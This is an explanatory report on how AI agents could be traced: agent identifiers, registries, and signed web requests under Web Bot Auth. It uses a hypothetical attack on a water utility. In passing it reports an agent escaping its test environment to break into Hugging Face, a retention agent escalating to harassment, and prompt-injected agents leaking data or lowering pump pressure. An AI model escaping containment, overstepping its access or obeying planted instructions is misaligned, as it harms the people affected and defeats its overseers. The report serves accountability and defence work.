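# Agent identifiers and activity logs for tracing AI agents

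## The problem of tracing an AI agent

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal with little human supervision by taking actions such as sending web requests, making payments or running code. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, with software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop for planning its next step. Tracing an agent means working back from something it did to the people and organisations behind it.

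Most proposals for tracing agents date from 2024 or later. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assessed three ways to learn who uses agents, where, how and why. Identifiers travel with an agent's requests and show which agent is involved. Real-time monitoring catches misbehaviour as it happens. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events later. As of November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review of the science, still described such schemes as early-stage and said it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

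### The parties around an agent

The developer builds the model or the software around it. The deployer runs the agent and offers it to users, the people or organisations it acts for. The developer and deployer are often the same company, but not always. Chan and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which deploys OpenAI's systems inside its own products. A service is any website, tool or API (an interface through which programs send requests) that the agent contacts. The compute provider supplies the machines and is usually a cloud company that rents out servers.

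Each of them sees a different slice of what the agent does.

| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Everything that enters and leaves the agent | What a service does with a request after receiving it |
| User | The instructions given and the results the agent reports | Many of the steps in between |
| Service | The requests that reach it | The user's instructions, the model, the agent's dealings with other services |
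| Developer selling access to a model | The text each customer account sends to the model and gets back | What the customer's software then does with that text |
| Compute provider | Which customer rents the machine, and when | The purpose of the work, or the content of encrypted traffic |

Most proposals start with deployers because they have by far the best view of what an agent does, though a deployer may choose not to store what it sees, to protect its users' privacy. But users can also run agents themselves, on their own hardware or on a rented server. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's summary of the 2024 work, concedes that tracing is much harder in that case, since the only party with a full view is the user under investigation.

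### A water utility under attack

Suppose two states are in a political crisis, and a water utility in one of them begins to receive hostile automated requests. The requests arrive every few seconds, all night, from a rented cloud server in a third country. The sender tries default passwords, probes the page where engineers set pump pressures, and switches tactics whenever the utility blocks one. Officials suspect the rival state, and ministers want to know by morning who is responsible.

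A victim of an attack by an AI agent can reasonably suspect a foreign state. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) cites an espionage campaign in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets. But the paper also cites a 2026 case in which no foreign government was involved. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. Nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to step in, so no one knew whose agent it was until the two investigations met. In the meantime, a victim worried about a rival state might well have blamed that state by mistake.

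For the utility, tracing comes down to five questions.

1. Which instance acted? An instance is one running agent, roughly one user's session, as distinct from the product it belongs to.
2. Who deployed it?
3. For which user was it acting?
4. On which model did it run?
5. Did a human direct the act?

The question about instances is how many agents acted, and it can be hard to answer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents to probe the router. Months later the FBI calls about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and no one will claim the agent that approved the routing. Copies of one model can have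 different tasks and memories, while agents on different models can work as a unit, so neither the model nor the product is a natural unit for counting agents. At the utility, the night's requests might have come from one persistent agent or from four hundred short-lived ones, and blocking or questioning "the agent" would mean something different in each case.

Arbel and his co-authors separate "thin" identity, which ties each act to some human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. They want thick identity because they think the law will eventually have to reward and punish AI systems directly. That aim is contested, and the utility does not need thick identity. It needs thin identity to answer questions two and three, which are what organisation ran the agent and what person the agent was working for. The model matters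 because, if the agent calls it over the internet, the company hosting it holds a record of the calls and can cut off the account.

The ministers' decision depends on the last question, and answering the other four does not settle it. Chocron and colleagues distinguish intentional harm, which the operator deploys the agent to cause, from harm the operator never sought. In one of their examples of unsought harm, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's API. In another, a customer-retention agent discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates to harassment. In a third, a browsing agent reads a web page containing planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and starts sending out its owner's data. The person who directed the act in that third case is neither the deployer nor the user. So the utility could trace its attacker to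 a company in the rival state and find that the company was also a victim.

### Why the usual clues fall short

The utility's own server log already holds some evidence. Each request carries a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. In the examples on MDN's reference page *User-Agent*, Google's crawler sends a line containing "Googlebot/2.1", the command-line tool curl sends "curl/7.64.1", and almost every browser's line starts with "Mozilla/5.0" for historical reasons. The sender can put anything in this field, so an attacker who copies Google's line will appear in the log as Google. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that even an honest agent driving a Chromium browser may want to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, and yet want the site to know that it is an agent.

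The IP address is harder to fake because replies must go to it, but it leads only to the cloud company. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance IP addressing*, a rented server by default gets its public address from a shared pool, and the address is not tied to the customer's account. When the customer stops the server, the address returns to the pool. Customers can reserve a permanent address, but an attacker has little reason to. The utility therefore has to ask who was using the address at a particular minute, since two unrelated customers may have had it at 02:14 and 05:30. Pauley and colleagues (2025), in a paper for the NDSS security conference, warn that attackers can exploit this turnover to send malicious traffic, evade limits on how many requests one address may make, and even receive traffic meant for another customer.

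Many users can also share one address at the same time. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured this in the logs of a large content delivery network, a company that serves web pages from machines near the reader. They looked for addresses whose hourly traffic follows a smooth daily curve, which appears only when many people's browsing is combined. In their test data, the combined traffic of about 75 subscribers was enough to pass the test consistently. Less than 2% of active addresses passed, but they produced over 40% of all traffic. Their share of traffic under IPv4, the older and still common address system, grew from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025.

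Most of that traffic comes from ordinary internet providers, and about 14% of it from clouds. Within the cloud traffic, search-engine crawlers, which run on their own schedule, did not follow the crowd's daily rise and fall in activity. A popular AI search engine's bot did, because it fetches pages whenever someone asks it a question. A service that blocks or blames an address used by such a bot is acting against everyone who used the search engine that day. Hsu and her co-authors conclude that security systems need to move beyond attribution by IP address.

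A site can also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the internet standard for these files, describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and that are "not a form of access authorization". Ignoring the file is weak evidence of hostility. Hsu and colleagues note that several companies treat a user-requested page fetch as the user's own visit and so do not apply robots.txt to it.

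A service can identify its customers by API key, a long secret string that it issues to each customer and that the customer's software sends with every request. The key works only at the service that issued it, so it can't help a utility trace an attacker to whom it never issued one. Meunier and Major argue that sharing a secret with every site an agent might visit would be impractical beyond a few partners, and insecure because the secrets get harder to change as the number of sites grows.

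The attacker may well have a key with the company that hosts the model, which can match the key to an account and perhaps to a name and a payment card. But the account belongs to an operator who may run many agents at once, each of which may start others, so it does not identify a single instance. The utility also cannot see the account. It has the harmful requests but cannot link them to a model, and the model company cannot tell which of its thousands of account-linked sessions sent requests to a water system.

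Tracing is still possible. Chocron and colleagues grant that investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders, and that human attackers pose the same difficulty. But they argue that agents will generate incidents faster than people can investigate them. They base this partly on an analogy with reports of software vulnerabilities, where submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and the US standards agency's backlog kept growing. The analogy is a fair warning about manual work, but it doesn't show how many agents go untraced. In the utility's case, a court order that takes six weeks in a third country would arrive too late for a minister who has to decide tonight.

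### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

The proposals for something better rest on a few pieces of standard cryptography.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, and even a small change to the message produces a very different string. With SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. If the utility hashes its log each night and gives the hash to a regulator, any later edit to that log can be detected, because the hash of the edited log won't match the one the regulator holds.

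A key pair consists of a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a linked public key, which the owner publishes. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the company that maintains the utility's pumps might publish the numbers 3 and 33 and keep the number 7 secret. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and use those factors to work out the secret 7. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of around six hundred digits, which is too large to factor with any publicly known method on today's computers.

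A digital signature combines hashing with a key pair. The signer hashes the message and then applies the private key to the hash. Suppose the maintenance company's message hashes to 4. The company raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The utility raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the hash the utility has computed from the message, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the message so that it hashed to 5, the check would have failed. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can sign. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) calls this property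 non-repudiation. A signature does not hide the message, and although it shows which key was used, a thief who has the private key can sign as well as the owner can.

Anyone can publish a key under the utility's name, so a visitor needs a way to check whose key it is. IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes the usual remedy, a certificate authority, which is an organisation that issues signed certificates binding a public key to an identity. When an engineer opens the utility's portal over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, the browser receives a certificate for the portal's domain name and checks the authority's signature on it before sending any password. Normally only the site proves its identity, so a hostile agent can connect to the portal over HTTPS and stay anonymous. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard by which agents sign their web requests, is an attempt to let sites verify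 agents' identities too.

### Authentication, authorisation and attribution

People tend to conflate authentication, authorisation and attribution when discussing agent identity. Authentication establishes who sent a request, authorisation determines whether the sender may take the requested action, and attribution determines who is responsible for what happened.

The maintenance company's agent shows how authentication, authorisation and attribution differ. It signs in each morning to read pump pressures, and the utility checks the signature against the company's public key, which is authentication. The utility's rules let the agent read pressures but not change them, which is authorisation. Then an engineer mistakenly widens the agent's permissions, and the agent follows an instruction planted in a supplier's web page and lowers the pressure across half the city. Authentication still worked,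 and the request was authorised in the sense that the system allowed it. Attribution means deciding whether the engineer, the maintenance company, the agent's developer or the author of the planted text should answer for the result, and the signature supplies only one of the facts needed. Meunier and Major's draft of Web Bot Auth states that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether it is benign or whether the request is authorised.

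The night-time attacker is the reverse case. It has not authenticated itself to anyone and has no permissions, and the officials care only about attribution. Official work has started with the easier case. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a possible NIST project on identifying agents, managing their permissions and linking their actions to human approval. It concentrates on agents inside enterprises, where the organisation has more control over them, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. That is a sensible place to begin, but the project would not initially cover the utility's attacker.

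Some remedies are possible before full attribution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists verification, attribution, and intervention when a system malfunctions or causes harm among the purposes of agent identifiers. The utility knows from the address which cloud company to call, and that company can switch off the server before anyone knows whose agent was running on it.

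## What an agent ID would contain

If each of the night's requests to the water utility had carried a trustworthy label, an engineer could have looked up the deployer and called it. Two 2024 papers by Alan Chan and his co-authors describe what such a label might contain. *Visibility into AI Agents*, from January, lays out the choices a designer would face. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues), from June, proposes a basic version that deployers could build.

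### Labels and agent cards

A designer has to decide which outputs carry the label. An image could carry a watermark, and a request to an API could carry a header, a line of information sent before the content. The deployer might label only the outputs that matter most, such as purchases or requests for computing power above a certain amount. The designer also has to decide who sees the label. When an agent makes a payment, the label could be visible to the bank, the recipient, the company running the bank's API or all of them. The label can also be more or less specific. "AI agent" is enough for someone who wants to know whether they are talking to a machine, but an investigator needs a label that identifies a particular agent.

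Chan and colleagues suggest adding an agent card, a record of further facts about the agent. The card would describe the underlying system, including its test results, past incidents and the other models it depends on. It would also describe the particular agent: whether a person or another agent started it, which tools it can use, what permissions it has and whether it has a set lifetime. It would name the people and companies involved, from the user to the compute provider, and give the agent's goal both as the user stated it and as the system appears to be pursuing it. The latter is hard to judge, and Chan and colleagues do not say who would do it. A full card would reveal a lot about the user, so they suggest asking for more detail only where the agent's work carries more risk.

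The June design is leaner. An ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any facts that might help someone dealing with the agent. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747, and a safety inspector can use it to find that aircraft's maintenance history.

An ID can contain attributes or link to them. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest a system card (the developer's description of a system and its test results), a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They leave out the user's name, which they think may belong in an ID only when the stakes are high, such as when a company uses an AI system to work with critical infrastructure. The ID of the maintenance company's agent at the water utility might therefore include the company's name.

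### Why the ID belongs to an instance

The June paper ties each instance to a user and a history of interaction. It uses this unit because the same product can behave very differently in two sessions. One customer asks an assistant to book a holiday, while another persuades it to send spam. In a third customer's session, the assistant reads a web page containing an attacker's instructions and follows them. A warning about the whole product would be unfair to the first customer. A warning about the third customer's account would also cover that person's other sessions, which are fine.

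Existing identifiers don't distinguish one instance of an AI system from another. A user account identifies a customer but not a session, an API key is meaningful only to the service that issued it, and a system card is the same for everyone. What one instance does usually doesn't affect another, unless the two interact or share something such as a bank account. But this separation can fail, for example if a programming error lets one instance interfere with another running on the same chip.

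The identifier takes the form system_identifier:instance_identifier, such as the made-up "helper-4.2:7f3a91c0". All instances of a product share the system identifier, and each has its own instance identifier. A service could use the instance identifier to block a single misbehaving session, while a regulator who had found a flaw in the product would look for the system identifier. The system identifier should change if the deployer switches the product to a different model.

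Sessions can also branch, merge and restart, so a deployer needs rules for when to issue a new ID.

| What happens | What the deployer does |
|---|---|
| A user opens a new chat | Issues a new instance identifier |
| A user reloads a saved session | Keeps the original ID, because the session's history still affects its behaviour; a new ID with a link to the old one would also work |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | Gives each branch its own ID, with a link to the session they came from |
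| A user combines several instances into a composite system | Issues a new ID for the composite, with links to its parts, which may go on running separately |
| A customer fine-tunes a model, training it further on new data | Issues a new system identifier, with a link to the original one |

The links matter most when one agent creates others. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an instance to run a personalised influence campaign, and it creates many descendants that each work on one person. A complaint about any one descendant looks minor. If that descendant's ID links to the parent's, an investigator can find the parent and then the other descendants.

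But a deployer can only record the links it sees. A user who copies an old conversation into a new chat breaks the link between them. Someone can also write their own program that questions two instances and merges their answers, and the deployer will see two ordinary sessions rather than one combined system. The deployer could search a user's sessions for similar text, but the authors think such an invasive search may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. Links can also break between companies. If a company builds another company's model into its product, it has to pass on the supplier's ID or the end user will never see it.

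### The scam-call scenario

Chan and colleagues describe how police might use these links to investigate a phone scam.

1. A user starts an agent and tells it to make scam calls.
2. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, and has each one place calls through a telephone service.
3. The telephone service receives each sub-agent's ID, which names the deployer and links to the original agent. It stores the ID with its record of the call.
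4. Some victims complain to the telephone company, which tells the police.
5. The police look up the calls, find the IDs and contact the deployers, if necessary with a warrant for the deployers' logs.
6. The police and the deployers follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and the user behind it.

If the telephone company had recorded the sub-agents' IP addresses, the police could ask internet providers to trace those instead of relying on IDs. That might take longer and require a separate warrant, but it could lead to the same person. On the paper's conservative reading, IDs would save investigators time in this case but might not let them do anything they couldn't do before. This may understate the value of IDs, since many users can share one IP address and a cloud address can change hands within hours.

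The scenario also requires a lot of cooperation. The scammer could choose deployers that don't issue IDs, or run the agents without a deployer. The proposed remedy is that the telephone service could refuse access to agents without IDs. Even then, if the original agent and a sub-agent run at different companies, neither company can link them alone. The first has to attach the original agent's ID to the request that starts the sub-agent, and the second has to copy it into the sub-agent's own ID. If either fails, the police can't trace the sub-agent back to the original agent.

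IDs would help more in another of the paper's scenarios, in which a recommendation agent malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading websites. Each site's operator can cancel the agent's API key, but the agent can still reach other sites, and no operator knows that others have the same problem. With one ID across all sites, the deployer would receive several reports about the same instance and could shut it down. According to the paper, nobody knows how much disruption such an agent would cause, and a deployer might ignore the reports.

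### When to trust an ID

An ID is only a claim until the recipient can check it. Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a recipient can trust one:

- the ID is the same as the one its author created;
- the claimed author really did create it;
- it belongs to the instance that presents it;
- the recipient trusts the author.

Each of the first three conditions rules out a kind of attack. One is tampering, in which someone changes the ID on its way to the recipient, perhaps to delete the record of a past incident. For chatbots and similar assistants, the authors expect TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, to prevent this. They leave other systems, such as self-driving cars, to future work.

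In ID spoofing, an attacker makes up an ID and claims that a reputable deployer issued it. To prevent this, the deployer can sign its IDs and have a certificate authority or similar third party vouch for its public key.

Instance spoofing is harder to stop because the attacker uses a real ID. If someone copies the ID of the maintenance company's agent and sends it to the utility along with requests from a hostile agent, the deployer's signature is still valid because the ID hasn't changed. The ID therefore has to be bound to what the agent sends, so that an ID copied from one message won't work with another. The paper suggests C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to images and other content, as a model for this. It offers all three remedies as illustrations and warns that weaknesses in the existing technology could carry over.

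They call an ID system verifiable if it defends against these three attacks. They leave open whether the recipient should trust the author, which they consider a complex social question. A verifiable ID can still be inaccurate. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card it published with the first. An ID for one of those versions could have carried a valid signature while linking to a document about an older model. The signature would only have shown who was responsible for the mistake. Regular audits might catch such errors.

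### Limits and the case for small trials

The largest gap in the June paper concerns agents that people run for themselves, since the design relies on a deployer to issue the ID. The authors hope for something like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that automatically issues free HTTPS certificates to websites. Without an easy way to get an ID, people who run their own agents could be locked out of services or forced to use a commercial deployer. The January paper suggests putting pressure on these people through the companies they depend on. Banks and other services could turn away agents without identifiers, and cloud companies could ask customers running agents on a large scale to prove that they had adopted such measures. Chan and colleagues worry that this would give a few large companies a view of much of society. They suggest several remedies, including voluntary standards, but concede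 that these standards may do nothing about malicious users, such as the utility's attacker.

People can also lend their IDs. An owner might hesitate because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation, but the owner can instead use the ID themselves and pass on what they obtain, as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. Some recipients will also ignore IDs or misread the test results attached to them.

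A false accusation may be the most serious danger. If an attacker presents someone else's ID, suspicion falls on an innocent person who may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. The more people rely on IDs, the harder it becomes to dispute one. Chan and colleagues therefore say an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation, or be treated as conclusive. At the utility, an ID that named a company in the rival state would justify a phone call but not retaliation.

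Agent IDs pose privacy risks even when the system works. An identifier alone reveals nothing about the user, but services could record it each time it appears and build a profile, as advertisers do with cookies. A government could force a deployer to disclose which user was behind an identifier. If agents with IDs come to deal mainly with each other, people may have to accept these risks to take part in ordinary online life.

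These doubts explain why the June paper recommends only limited experiments. The benefits rest on hypothetical cases, and the paper leaves open what information an ID should carry and what would justify turning an agent away. It suggests trying IDs where agents can do the most damage, such as when they move money or contact people. A service could admit agents without IDs but limit how many requests they make. Deployers could also add links between parent and descendant instances, as a simple test of whether instance IDs are useful. These recommendations go further than the January paper, which asked only for more research. Starting with limited experiments was sensible, because a mistaken rate limit is easier to remove than a mistaken universal requirement.

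### From labels to registries

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of an ID into three parts. Identity binding connects an agent or its actions to a legal person, such as a human or a company. Certification covers claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. The agent ID itself identifies the instance and carries the other information.

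Identity binding need not make anyone's name public. Other drivers can't identify a car's owner from its number plate, but the authorities can. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could similarly hold the names, though they leave open who should be able to request them and when. They are also wary of certifiers. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and Edelman found evidence in 2009 that the sites it had certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

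They also point out that an ID is useless unless other parties recognise it, so the first deployer to issue IDs gains very little. A tool for undoing an agent's mistakes, by contrast, helps even the first company to install it. They leave open whether there should be a registry of agent IDs.

Several proposals from 2026 assume that AI agents should have identifiers. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. An agent would register with a third party, which would record the person or company responsible for it and issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Other parties could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile. The profile would list the agent's models and provider, the person it acts for and what that person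 has authorised. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it through due legal process if the agent caused harm. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu think industry could start building this without a new law.

In existing login standards, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different identifier for the same customer, so that services cannot combine their records. If the workshop's design works the same way, it would address the worry about cookie-like tracking. But it would also make the malfunctioning recommendation agent harder to spot, because the websites would report different identifiers and only the registry could link them to one agent.

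Other proposals put the responsible person into the identifier. In *MAGIQ* (2026), a system for governing groups of agents, the user chooses a name for the agent, and the ID combines it with the username, as in "maria:shopper". The provider checks that the ID is unique, verifies the signatures and ties the agent to the user and to one of the user's devices. Anyone who sees the ID can read the username in it, whereas an identifier in the 2024 form reveals nothing about the user by itself. But the ID is the same in every session, so it would not show which of Maria's conversations went wrong.

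Registration also needs to benefit deployers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses a proposal by Werbach that borrows from corporate law. At the basic level, an agent gets a unique identifier that makes it visible to the legal system. At the standard level, the register also records the agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy. In exchange, the deployer gets legal protections.

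Arbel and colleagues propose registering a company instead of an agent. AI systems would run this "A-corp", which would have identifiable human owners and could own property and make contracts. Every official act would need the company's digital certificate, and the AI in charge could pass limited powers to others. Any act with the certificate could be traced to the same owners, so nobody would have to decide whether seventeen copies of an assistant were one agent or seventeen. Hadfield and her co-authors are more cautious about giving AI systems legal standing. They argue that existing liability law may be enough, and that owners could use such a company to escape blame. An agent breaking into a water utility would also have no reason to show its certificate, or any other kind of registration. Arbel and his co-authors accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and call for legal mandates.

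Even an honest registration may not describe what is running today. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue that current credentials, such as certificates, can show that a particular program made a request, but not which model produced it or whether planted instructions had changed the agent's goal. Their example of a weak label is the "Agent Card" in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. The operator writes the card and can sign it, but no outsider confirms the description of the agent.

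*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an operator registers an agent, builds up a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one. To prevent this, the paper proposes an ID that combines a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a record of who delegated authority to the agent. The behavioural check would flag a change in the agent's behaviour even if the registry had approved the new model.

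Otsuka and his co-authors doubt that behaviour can identify an agent, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. Ramil and colleagues measure performance over time, which should smooth out some of that variation. But their method can't identify agents that run too briefly to measure, such as a sub-agent that makes three phone calls and shuts down.

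## How a signed web request works and what it proves

Web Bot Auth is narrower than the registries in those proposals, and some websites already check its signatures. An automated program signs each web request, and the receiving site checks the signature against a key that the program's operator has published. The operator and the site don't need to set up an account or share a secret beforehand. The site learns the web address where the key is published, but not which agent instance, user or model is behind the request.

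Suppose the maintenance company owns the domain pumpcare.example and the water utility's portal is at portal.utility.example. Each morning, the company's agent opens the portal's page for pump 7.

### From a key pair to a checked request

The company first generates a key pair. It keeps the private key where the agent can use it and puts the public key in a key directory, a short file at a fixed location on its own domain (/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory). Meunier and Major, whose draft defines the protocol, forbid the simpler option of a secret shared by both sides. With a shared secret, the utility could produce any signature itself, so a signature would be poor evidence of who sent a request.

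The directory lists each public key with its algorithm, the dates between which it is valid and a label. The label is a SHA-256 hash of the key, so a site can recompute it rather than trust the directory. In Meunier and Major's sample directory, the key is valid for thirty days, and other servers may keep a copy of the file for a day before fetching it again.

The company then chooses which parts of the request to sign. Signing everything would make the signature fragile, because machines between the agent and the site often alter a request on its way, for example by reordering the end of a long address, and a change to any signed part breaks the signature. In *Signing HTTP Messages*, Backman, Richer and Sporny (2020) drafted a general method for signing selected parts of a message, partly to cope with such changes. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published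 the finished method as RFC 9421. In *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Rijo (2026) dates the standard to February 2024 and describes Web Bot Auth as a thin layer of rules on top of it.

Under those rules, the agent must sign both the address of its own key directory and either the site's domain name or the full address of the page. Everything else is optional. The maintenance company's agent also signs the method, which is GET for reading a page and POST for sending data, and the path, which is the part of the address after the domain name.

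The agent writes the chosen parts out as lines of text, adds a line containing the time and a few other settings, and signs the whole text with the private key. It doesn't send this text. It sends an ordinary request with three extra headers. Here is the request, with line breaks added, two long strings cut short and the https prefix left off the company's address:

```
GET /pumps/7/pressure HTTP/1.1
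Host: portal.utility.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="pumpcare.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796104800;
    expires=1796104860;
    keyid="NFcWBst6...";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:kX3vQz8b...:
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Where the portal can find the company's keys |
| Signature-Input | The signed parts, in brackets, followed by the settings; "@authority" is the portal's domain name |
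| created | When the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970: here, 06:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 |
| expires | When the signature lapses: here, one minute later |
| keyid | The hash of the public key, which shows which key in the directory to use |
| tag | The signature's purpose, so that the portal can discard signatures made for something else |
| Signature | The signature itself |
| sig1 | A label that ties the three headers together, since one request can carry several signatures |

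When the request arrives, the portal looks for a recent copy of the company's directory. If it has none, it fetches one over HTTPS. It must reject anything other than a normal successful response and must not follow redirects.

Fetching the directory is also risky, because a stranger chose the address that the portal's server will visit. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the utility's network, which the portal may be able to reach even though outsiders can't, or could supply an enormous file to tie up the server. Meunier and Major recommend refusing private addresses and limiting the file's size, the number of keys in it and the time spent waiting for it.

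The portal finds the key that matches the keyid, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature against that text. The check would fail if someone had changed "/pumps/7" to "/pumps/8" in transit. The portal also checks that the signature hasn't expired.

Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish three results. A request is verified if it passes every check, invalid if its signature is wrong or out of date, and unverified if the site can't tell, perhaps because the company's directory is offline. A site should not trust an unverified request as much as a verified one, or be as suspicious of it as of a forgery. A site can also refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature.

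The utility could run these checks itself or leave them to a proxy, a server that receives traffic on its behalf. According to Rijo, most sites that check signatures use a proxy, which lets one copy of a directory serve many sites.

### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the utility knows that someone with the private key signed the method, domain name and path, and that the server for pumpcare.example was serving the matching public key when the portal fetched the directory. The utility can record that address, limit the number of requests made under it or block it, much as it does now with IP addresses.

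The address stays the same when the company replaces its keys, so the portal can recognise the party it dealt with last month. This continuity is the protocol's main aim, and it makes a signature more useful than an IP address from a shared pool.

A signature helps with only one of the utility's five questions, who deployed the agent, and it leads to a domain name, not directly to a company. An attacker could register pumpcare-support.example, publish a key there and pass every check. If the utility blocked that domain, the attacker could register another the next day. Meunier and Major accept this. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, and they don't try to stop anyone from abandoning an address.

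The address can be even weaker evidence when an agent points to a particular file of keys instead of the standard directory, which is the only location reserved for whoever controls the domain. HTTPS confirms which host served the file, but thousands of customers may have pages on that host. A key on one customer's page is therefore weak evidence about the company that runs the hosting service.

The signature also doesn't identify an instance. A company running forty agents could sign all their requests with one key. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys and directories for agents they want to tell apart, and a deployer could in principle do this for every session. But the standard location allows only one directory per domain name, so each session would need its own subdomain, and a site would have to fetch a new directory for each session.

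Other standards have the same difficulty. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion of OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another. OAuth's designers have not always distinguished a piece of software from a particular running copy of it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task, where it is unclear what a service needs to know about the subagent.

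Leaving out the user was deliberate, because a key that belonged to one person would let every site track that person. Meunier and Major suggest that a key represent a company, a role or a program instead. This protects privacy, but one address may then stand for a great many people. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents that act for millions of people while servers see only the intermediaries. As a partial remedy, sites can now use a hashed user ID to act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026).

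None of the three headers refers to the agent's model, so the maintenance company could replace the model and the utility would see no difference in the signature.

In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a browser running on someone else's server. The browser adds its own signature, which covers the agent's signature and must also cover every part of the request that the agent signed. Otherwise, someone could copy both signatures onto a different request. The site can then tell that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it, which is a matter for delegation standards.

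The utility's night-time attacker would have no reason to sign requests. A missing signature isn't suspicious in itself, because most web requests are unsigned. As Meunier and Major point out, a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person or a program, or whether it is hiding something.

### Replays, bodies and stolen keys

If the company had signed only the required minimum, the portal's domain name and the address of its own directory, anyone who obtained the three headers could attach them to a different request to the same portal, such as a POST that lowers the pressure at pump 7. The signature would still be valid because it didn't cover the method or the path. HTTPS hides the headers from outsiders, but a proxy that handles the portal's traffic can read them, and they may end up in a log that many employees can open.

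The copied headers don't work at any other site because the agent's signature covers the portal's domain name. They also stop working when the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, which could give a thief most of a working day to use a copied signature. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo, because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. Developers could easily choose much weaker settings by accident. Some of the draft's test examples sign only the minimum and remain valid for a hundred years, and Meunier and Major warn readers not to copy those settings.

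Signing the method and path prevents this attack, but someone could still resend an exact copy of the original request. Repeating a command to lower a pump's pressure by five per cent a dozen times might do harm, although repeating a request to read the pressure would not.

The usual defence is a nonce, a random value that the agent includes in the signature and never uses again. The portal keeps a list of the nonces it has received and rejects any request that repeats one. If the portal runs on several servers, they need to share the list, or an attacker could send the copy to a server that hasn't received the original. RFC 9421 provides for nonces, but Web Bot Auth lets each site decide whether to require them.

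An agent that reuses one signature for many requests over the same connection can refer back to the earlier headers instead of sending them again. Creating a new signature for every request takes more space and computing time. Meunier and Major don't think the savings justify a reusable signature, which works like a password for anyone who copies it.

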